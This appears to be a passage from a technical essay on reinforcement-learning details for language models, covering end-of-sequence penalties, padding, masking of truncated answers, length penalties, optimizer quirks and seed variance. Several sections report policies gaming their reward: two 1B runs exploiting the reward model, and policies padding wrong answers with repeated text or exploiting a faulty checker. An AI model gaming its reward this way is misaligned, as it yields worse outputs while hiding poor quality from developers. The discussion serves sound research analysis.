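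The paper doesn't state whether these printed scores include the shift, but they probably do. The four human summaries in the same tables score −1.66, 0.11, 1.34 and 2.43. Their average is 0.56, close to the 0 expected with the shift. On the validation pairs, the 6.9B reward models averaged 4.78, and their lowest scores averaged −3.0. Two ordinary SFT summaries would be unlikely to score below −3.0 if the printed scores were on the same scale.

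Four summaries are too few to show whether the printed scores include the shift, but this barely affects the conclusion. If the scores don't include it, subtracting the human average would raise −3.42 above −1 only if that average were below −2.42, which the four printed summaries make very unlikely.

| Finished responses | Average score | Score if unfinished | Gain from finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
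| 2019 style tasks, original model | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Seven printed TL;DR summaries, SFT models | −1.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Seven printed TL;DR summaries, PPO models | 3.2 | −1 | 4.2 |

The printed summaries are examples from only four Reddit posts. The 6.9B reward model scored them, but 1B and 2.8B policies wrote them, and those policies probably trained against reward models of their own size. The table therefore shows that −1 could have been too high for some posts, but it doesn't prove that the incentive was backward at the start of training.

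This didn't cause a lasting problem. Huang and colleagues report that their final models always learned to end their summaries. The SFT model had already learned to produce the EOS token, and as PPO raised the scores of finished summaries, −1 became a substantial penalty. A lower value would be safer at the start, and a developer could choose one by scoring a few hundred SFT responses and setting $c$ below nearly all of the scores.

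### Replacing the score or subtracting from it

Hugging Face recommends the EOS trick in the documentation of TRL's PPO trainer, but uses the name for a different operation. The setting `missing_eos_penalty` subtracts a positive constant from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. Hugging Face used a constant of 1.0 in its TL;DR test, but the default is no penalty.

The two operations can give very different results. The example summary ends with "leave me alone?" The next table shows what would happen if the length limit cut the summary off earlier, assuming the program reads the reward model's output at the last token.

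| Last token | Reward model's output | Replace with −1 | Subtract 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "leave" | −4.63 | −1 | −5.63 |
| "alone" | −1.83 | −1 | −2.83 |
| Question mark | 0.24 | −1 | −0.76 |
| EOS token | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

One advantage of subtraction is that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gap between finished and unfinished responses, as it does with replacement. But subtraction keeps the undefined output that the original trick was meant to remove. It works here mainly because the outputs before the EOS token happen to be low. If a reward model's mid-sentence outputs were high, subtracting 1 might not make an unfinished response score lower than a finished one.

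Both versions depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by 2 without changing the constant doubles a subtracted penalty relative to the other differences in score between responses.

### One token for both EOS and padding

The EOS trick can teach a policy to end its responses only if the policy sometimes produces an EOS token. A common shortcut in supervised fine-tuning can prevent the policy from producing one.

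GPT-2 has no official padding token because its pretraining joins texts end to end, separated by EOS tokens, and so needs no padding. Many programs therefore also use the EOS token for padding. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided this by padding with a token ID outside the vocabulary, and Huang and colleagues add a separate padding token.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a summary with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$ is the sum of $-\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$ over the unmasked positions. The last token, $y_L$, is the EOS token, and its term teaches the model to stop. If EOS is also used as the padding token, a program that masks every token matching the padding token also masks $y_L$. The model then doesn't learn when to end a summary, and often continues until it reaches the length limit.

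PPO can't easily teach a policy to finish its responses if almost every response gets −1. The value function soon predicts −1, the advantages shrink toward 0, and the policy has few finished responses to learn from.

Using the same token for padding and EOS can also change where the score is read. A program that reads the score one position before the first padding token would treat the EOS token as padding and read the output before it. In the example summary, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65.

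The shortcut is safe if the program masks by position instead of by token, keeping everything up to and including the first EOS token. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL's documentation for group-based training, the trainer uses the EOS token for padding if the tokenizer has no padding token. That doesn't cause the problem by itself, but a developer should check that the loss still includes one EOS token per finished response. TRL's PPO trainer logs the number of EOS tokens generated, so a developer can see whether the policy has learned to stop.

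### Cut-off answers in long reasoning

Penalizing a response for not finishing can punish good reasoning in mathematics, because an argument cut off at 20,000 tokens may be correct up to that point. The penalty makes more sense for TL;DR summaries, since a summary that needs more than 53 tokens has failed at its task.

Tülu 3 penalized unfinished responses heavily, giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −10 for a response without an EOS token. If half of the finished answers are correct, they average 5 points, so finishing adds 15 points on average, while being correct rather than wrong adds only 10. This does little harm on grade-school problems with short solutions. On harder problems, it would encourage the policy to stop and guess as it nears the length limit.

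Without an explicit penalty, an answer cut off at the length limit usually gets the same reward as a wrong one, because the checker finds no final answer. *PAEC* (2026) describes this effect. It trained reasoning models with a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of the responses at first and fewer later. The paper notes that the limit may select against very long answers and the policy seems to adapt to the available length. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average gain in reward from finishing equals the accuracy of finished answers, so it is 0.9 on easy problems but only 0.05 on problems the policy rarely solves.

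#### Masking

DAPO's developers instead removed cut-off responses from the loss, which they call overlong filtering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes this as a factor $m_i$ for each response, which is 1 if the response contains an EOS token and 0 otherwise. The factor appears in both the sum of the token losses and the token count by which that sum is divided.

Masking changes what the policy learns about length. Suppose the baseline is the average reward of the finished responses, $\bar s$. The expected gradient at the first step is then proportional to

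$$\nabla(q\,\bar s) - \bar s\,\nabla q \;=\; q\,\nabla\bar s.$$

This improves the finished responses but doesn't raise or lower the probability of finishing. If cut-off responses still count as zeros in the group's average, the finished ones get larger advantages and training still favors finishing, though less strongly.

Overlong filtering, the first in DAPO's series of changes, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Only the last change, which replaced prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong, produced a larger gain. TRL can mask truncated responses with `mask_truncated_completions`, but the option is off by default. Its default length limit is 256 tokens, so training a reasoning model without changing either setting would treat most long answers as failures.

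Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, later found drawbacks to masking when they trained Qwen3 models to write code. They compared masking all, some or none of the cut-off responses. More masking made responses grow toward the length limit faster and vary less. With full masking, performance rose quickly to an early peak and then fell sharply. Masking fewer responses slowed the initial gains but led to a higher peak.

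Their method sets a response's advantage to zero only if four conditions hold:

- the response reached the maximum length
- it is correct or incomplete, rather than wrong
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them
- a random draw selects it, with a fixed probability

Other cut-off responses keep their usual advantages, so training still pushes the policy to finish its responses. In the masking comparison, this approach was more stable than either extreme and ended with better performance.

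The third condition is meant to keep penalizing a model that gets stuck in a loop. Taken literally, it detects only loops whose length divides 128. It would miss a 30-token sentence that repeats until the limit, because the two blocks would start at different points in the sentence.

The full method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the LiveCodeBench coding test to 23.3%, compared with 20.4% for a simplified version of DAPO without masking and 19.3% for GRPO. Training and testing both used a 4,000-token limit. When Li and colleagues doubled the limit for testing, their model improved to 24.0% and the other two didn't change. The method also chooses its sampling temperature differently, so masking may not account for the whole gain.

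#### Gradual penalties

A gradual penalty warns the policy before it reaches the limit. DAPO allows 16,384 tokens without a penalty and then lowers the reward in a straight line over the next 4,096. For a response of length $L$, the deduction is

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{L-16{,}384}{4{,}096},\;0,\;1\right).$$

DAPO's length penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward for an answer of 18,432 tokens and 1 from the reward for an answer that reaches the limit of 20,480. Adding this penalty raised DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%.

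In Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists TRL settings for reproducing published methods, `soft_punish_cache=4096` is the width of the penalty zone. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a similar name for the length at which the penalty starts, so the two are easy to confuse. Putting 4,096 into that formula would start the deduction 12,288 tokens too early, and a 10,000-token answer would lose 0.36 instead of nothing.

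The *Paper Index* uses masking and the gradual penalty together. The loss then excludes any answer that hits the limit, so the full deduction of 1 can affect the policy only through the group's average. The penalty acts directly only through answers that finish inside the penalty zone, which train the policy to finish sooner.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* varies the reward with response length over the whole range of lengths. Shorter correct answers get a higher reward, and longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty, which encourages longer attempts at problems the policy can't yet solve. The policy can also reduce the penalty by padding a wrong answer with repeated text, so the method adds a separate penalty for repeated phrases.

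#### Using the cutoff to shorten answers

Some developers in 2026 want the pressure toward shorter answers that masking removes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is correct and no longer than a chosen threshold, and 0 to every other answer. The paper adopts this rule because earlier work had found that it could match more complicated length rewards when combined with a suitable training objective. The threshold reflects how long an answer should be, whereas DAPO's limit mainly reflects the compute available for generating text.

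The best response length is hard to know in advance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several length-control methods across three models and two kinds of task. As average length increased, the accuracy of individual answers rose and then fell. The most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate, but individual answers varied more around it. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one can therefore set a higher length limit than one who uses a single answer. The best penalty strength also varied between methods and models, so a value that works in one setup needs retesting in another.

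## Why small details change the outcome, and when they do not

A small change in PPO code can alter results because it also changes another setting, because an early difference grows during training, or because the policy gets better at raising a score that measures quality poorly. Some reported effects may be due to chance or response length.

### One change can hide another

Many settings are measured in the same units as the score, so rescaling the score changes their effect. The table shows what happens if a developer adds 3 to every score or doubles every score without changing the other settings, assuming the program recomputes its statistics from the new scores.

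| Operation or setting | Adding 3 to every score | Doubling every score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty in the token rewards | Same best policy | Acts like halving $\beta$ |
| Fixed gain and bias | Cancels | Cancels |
| Fixed clip limits on raw scores | Different responses reach the limits | Different responses reach the limits |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference response | Cancels | Changes the reward's shape |
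| Score of −1 for unfinished responses | Finishing gains 3 points more | Changes the gain from finishing |
| Subtracting 1 from unfinished responses | No effect | Penalty counts half as much |
| Reward whitening with the mean restored | Changes the charge or bonus per token | Changes the charge or bonus per token |
| Advantage whitening | Cancels once the value function adjusts | Overall size cancels, but the effect on $\beta$ remains |
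| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | Cancels | Cancels |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | Cancels | Doubles the advantages |
| Clip range for the ratio | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Clip range for value predictions | Predictions may have 3 points further to move | Range counts half as much |

Suppose a developer divides the scores by 1.9, roughly the standard deviation of the 6.9B summary scorer's outputs. The KL penalty becomes 1.9 times as strong relative to the score. Value predictions can move 1.9 times as far relative to the spread of scores, and the −1 for an unfinished summary equals −1.9 on the old scale. An experiment that adds only this division therefore tests several changes at once. Dividing $\beta$, the value clip range and the −1 by 1.9 as well would prevent these side effects.

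Some rescaling is harmless. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) trained small bilingual language models and capped the size of the whole gradient at 1. After warm-up, the gradient exceeded the cap in at least 98.7% of updates, with typical sizes of 2.6 to 3.6, so the cap divided almost every gradient by a similar number. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels a constant factor, which suggests that the cap had little effect, but the paper didn't train the same models without it.

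A setting can also be switched on and have no effect. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school math, using responses from an outdated copy of the policy that was refreshed only every 96 updates. One group of runs had PPO's clipping switched on, with a range of 0.2. Their accuracy peaked at 73 to 74% and ended at 11%, 28% and 10%, so clipping appeared to have failed.

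The clip fraction was exactly zero at every update because the program had recomputed the "old" probabilities with the current policy instead of using those recorded at sampling time. With one gradient step per batch, every ratio was therefore 1, and clipping had no effect. The policy's KL divergence from the copy that generated the responses still reached 7 to 9 per token. When Pan weighted tokens by the ratio of current to recorded probabilities, capped at 2, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%.

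The importance-ratio correction matters much less when the data are fresher or the steps smaller. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) removed it from GRPO, DAPO and GSPO on a number puzzle, using a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and stability hardly changed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains why mathematically. As the learning rate approaches zero, the ratios approach 1 and clipping becomes inactive. A ratio of 1.02 changes a token's gradient by only 2%. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the ratio matters, and both be correct, if the policy moved much further from the one that generated its data in one study than in the other.

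### Early differences can grow

The Adam optimizer provides the best-documented example of a tiny difference in code that changes the first updates. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them for their low early values, giving $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ at step $t$. With a learning rate $\eta$, PyTorch changes each weight by

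$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow adds $\epsilon$ before correcting the squared average, which is equivalent to

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon/\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}.$$

Here $b_2$ is the decay rate of the running average of squared gradients, usually 0.999. The same $\epsilon$ is therefore effectively 31.6 times larger in TensorFlow at step 1, 10 times at step 10, and 1.3 times at step 1,000.

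At the first step, $\hat m_1$ is the gradient $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is its absolute value. PyTorch therefore moves the weight by $\eta\,|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$ and TensorFlow by $\eta\,|g|/(|g|+31.6\,\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the size of this first step depends on the gradient as follows:

| Gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow | PyTorch's step is larger by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.99 $\eta$ | 0.76 $\eta$ | 1.3 times |
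| $10^{-5}$ | 0.50 $\eta$ | 0.031 $\eta$ | 16 times |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.091 $\eta$ | 0.0032 $\eta$ | 29 times |

In their 2023 reproduction, Huang and colleagues replayed the prompts, responses and rewards recorded from OpenAI's program. They compared three optimizers after the first two epochs: OpenAI's original, PyTorch's Adam, and a PyTorch version with TensorFlow's placement of $\epsilon$.

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
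| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate KL divergence from the sampling policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.0046 | 0.0202 | 0.0052 |
| Standard deviation of the ratio | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

Moving $\epsilon$ alone brought the PyTorch program's values back close to the originals, so its placement caused most of the discrepancy. With PyTorch's Adam, clipping affected about one token in 50 instead of one in 220.

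Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference could compound. The average change in a token's log-probability was 1.7 times as large with PyTorch's Adam, so the next batch would start with a larger KL penalty. Training might then mainly reduce that penalty instead of raising the score.

Their full training runs partly support this idea. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about as well with either optimizer, even though the early updates differed. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, had much larger spikes in KL divergence and score with PyTorch's version. In one sentiment run, the KL divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the target of 6. Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller raises $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates, which is too slow to stop an early spike.

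The post doesn't explain why the larger model was more sensitive. One possibility is that larger models have smaller gradients per weight. The table of first steps shows that the placement of $\epsilon$ matters most when gradients are small.

Modern settings can make the difference negligible. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$, far below most gradients, so both placements give nearly the same step. It also raises the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, which limits any early jump.

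A fault early in training can lower reward long after the fault ends. In a second program, Pan trained on responses that were meant to be 32 updates old. Until enough old batches had accumulated, the program reused the first one, so the first 33 updates trained on the same 48 responses. All four runs with ratio-weighted gradients fell to zero reward after update 50. With a new batch at every update, the same method averaged a reward of 0.70 in both of its runs.

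A method that didn't use the recorded probabilities performed similarly with and without the fault, so repeating a batch was harmful only in combination with the ratio. Someone who compared the methods using only the faulty program would have attributed the harm to the method that used the ratio rather than to the fault.

Response length can create another such loop. In the scaling study, training typically became unstable once 10 to 15% of responses hit the length limit, and performance didn't recover without intervention. A loss-averaging choice that slightly lengthens responses could therefore destabilize training at a limit of 14,000 tokens but be harmless at 32,000.

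### A better optimizer can produce a worse model

If the score is a poor measure of quality, a detail that improves optimization can make the final model worse. In an extreme case, the two failed 1B runs in the TL;DR replication beat the other runs on the training objective, yet GPT-3.5 preferred fewer than 20% of their summaries to the human-written ones.

With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the two policies' KL divergences of about 50 and 85 led to penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points, or 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations of the 1B reward model's scores. The policies needed higher scores to offset these penalties. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so an average token was at least 2.6 times as probable under the first policy as under the SFT model, and at least five times as probable under the second. Policies this far from the SFT model write text that the reward model was never trained to score.

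Huang and colleagues note that these runs are fine from an optimization point of view. A developer who chose settings by the training objective would have picked the ones used in these runs. In this setup, an operation that slowed learning could have looked like an improvement to a human reader only because the policy would have exploited the reward model less.

The two failures alone don't prove that small models are more vulnerable. If two of the 12 runs had failed at random, there would have been a 9% chance that both were among the four 1B runs. The stronger evidence is that the 1B reward model, unlike the larger ones, agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance.

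This explanation applies less when a program checks the answer, because a higher reward on math problems then usually means more correct answers. A policy can still exploit a faulty checker.

### Chance and response length

Training runs that differ only in their random seed give different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated supervised fine-tuning with different seeds and found that results varied about twice as much as suggested by the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. In reinforcement learning on code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points across three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

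Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With three runs per setting, two averages must differ by about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. The threshold falls to 1.5 points with five runs and 0.9 with ten. Confirming the one-point gain that DAPO reported from per-token averaging would therefore take about ten runs of each version.

Trying many settings makes lucky results more likely. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained web-browsing agents in a grid of 18 runs. If all 18 settings were equally good, the best run would still lie, on average, 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. One setting appeared to beat the supervised model, but over six training seeds its success rate averaged 49.7%, against 49.1% for the supervised model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026)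 guards against this by running PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) with five seeds each, as well as searching broadly over settings.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO, using five runs of each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best beat plain DPO by 4.1 points on grade-school math, with a p-value of 0.013, which would count as significant in a paper about one method. But with 19 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO met this threshold, and it was 11.5 points worse than plain DPO. Some versions may still be better than plain DPO, because five runs may be too few to detect a real four-point gain at such a strict threshold.

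Bugs can also stop seeds from varying the runs as intended. Li discovered that a data-loading bug had made runs with different seeds identical. After the fix, the standard deviation reached 2.0 points for one method at 3 billion parameters. Pan found that the launch script had overwritten the data seed for one method, so its three runs all used the same order of problems. With the intended seeds, the average lead of Pan's new method over the ratio-weighted one shrank to 0.9 points.

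The next table shows how many repeated runs the main studies used. The count of ten seeds for the 2023 reproduction comes from its code page, *lm human preference details*.

| Study | Repeated runs | What they can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engstrom and colleagues | At least 80 agents per average | Moderate differences on robot tasks |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | 10 per style task | That the new program's learning curves match the original's |
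| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 4 per model size | Large gains from PPO, but not small effects of whitening |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | 3 of the final recipe | Differences in final pass rate above about 0.02 |
| Pan | 3 data orders per main comparison | Collapses, but not gaps of a point or two |
| Li | 5 per DPO version | Large differences between versions |

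Running more seeds doesn't remove a bias that affects every run, and the most common source of such bias is response length. Suppose that, whichever model is tested, a judge prefers 70% of its long summaries and 50% of its short ones to the human-written versions. A model that writes long summaries 60% of the time then wins 62% of comparisons, and one that writes them 30% of the time wins 56%, a six-point gap that comes entirely from length.

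Comparing only summaries of similar relative length, as in the TL;DR replication, removes this length bias, but it can also hide a real improvement if readers prefer longer summaries because they contain more of the post. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people would also rate longer summaries higher, as GPT-3.5 did.

### Final level or speed

The strongest evidence that many details matter little comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the 2025 study that introduced a recipe called ScaleRL. It fits each run's pass rate $R$ on held-out math problems to a curve in the computation used, $C$:

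$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A choice that changes $A$ affects how good the model can become, while one that changes only $B$ or $C_{\text{mid}}$ affects how soon it gets there.

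The fitted curves for two batch sizes show why the distinction matters:

| Batch size | Final level $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$, GPU-hours | Share of gain at 4,000 GPU-hours | Share at 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 70% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 15% | 98% |

A short experiment would favor the small batch, but the large one ends higher.

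Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The study measured the pass rate every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. It first changed one choice at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO. Each run used about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or more when a version was stable. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. But computing the logits in 32-bit precision raised the final level, $A$, from 0.52 to 0.61. With DAPO's loss, raising the upper clip limit increased $A$ up to a point and then lowered it.

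The study then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All these versions reached the same final level $A$ to within the 0.02 margin estimated from three runs of the full recipe. Even 32-bit precision made little difference. Replacing ScaleRL's CISPO loss, which never removes a token's gradient, with DAPO's clipped loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left $A$ about the same.

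Using 32-bit precision mattered greatly in one recipe and hardly at all in another. This is probably because it reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, and GRPO and DAPO are more sensitive to that mismatch than ScaleRL. The benefit returned when the researchers trained a larger mixture-of-experts model with ScaleRL, so a detail that appears redundant can still protect a run when the model or another setting changes.

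The early estimates of $A$ are less certain than those from the long runs. The fits exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours and use one point per 100 steps, or about 150 GPU-hours, so a 4,000-hour run provides only about 17 points for fitting three numbers. The baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so it might never have reached its estimated final level. The choice of curve also matters. For the longest run, a power law fitted to the first half predicted a final pass rate of 1.0, while the sigmoid predicted 0.645, close to where the run leveled off.

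*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more computation than most runs use. Both the sigmoid and a simple logarithmic curve fitted its data well. For mathematics, predictions were reliable up to twice the computation used to fit the curve, but they varied more for coding and planning. ScaleRL's main extrapolations stay within this factor of two, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours and from 50,000 to 100,000.

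ScaleRL has no value function, KL penalty or learned reward model. Its results are good evidence that the choice of advantage normalization often matters little for math problems with checkable answers, but they don't show how to scale a reward model's score, initialize a critic or clip the critic's predictions.

Gan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, using a grid of learning rates, KL coefficients, seeds, initializations and clip limits. Only the learning rate had a clear effect. The success rate was 52.7% at $3\times10^{-6}$, 33.3% at $10^{-5}$ and zero at $2\times10^{-5}$, compared with 49.1% before reinforcement learning. Varying the KL coefficient, initialization or clip limit changed the success rate by at most two points.

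Two percentage points is about one of the 55 test episodes, so the grid could not have detected a small effect. Its 18 runs also covered few combinations of the five settings. The agent had little room to improve on these tasks, so no setting could have helped much. The same recipe raised success by up to 22 points on tasks where the agent already succeeded more often when sampling than when always choosing its most probable action. A comparison of PPO details therefore needs a task on which training can improve the model, or even an important detail will appear not to matter.
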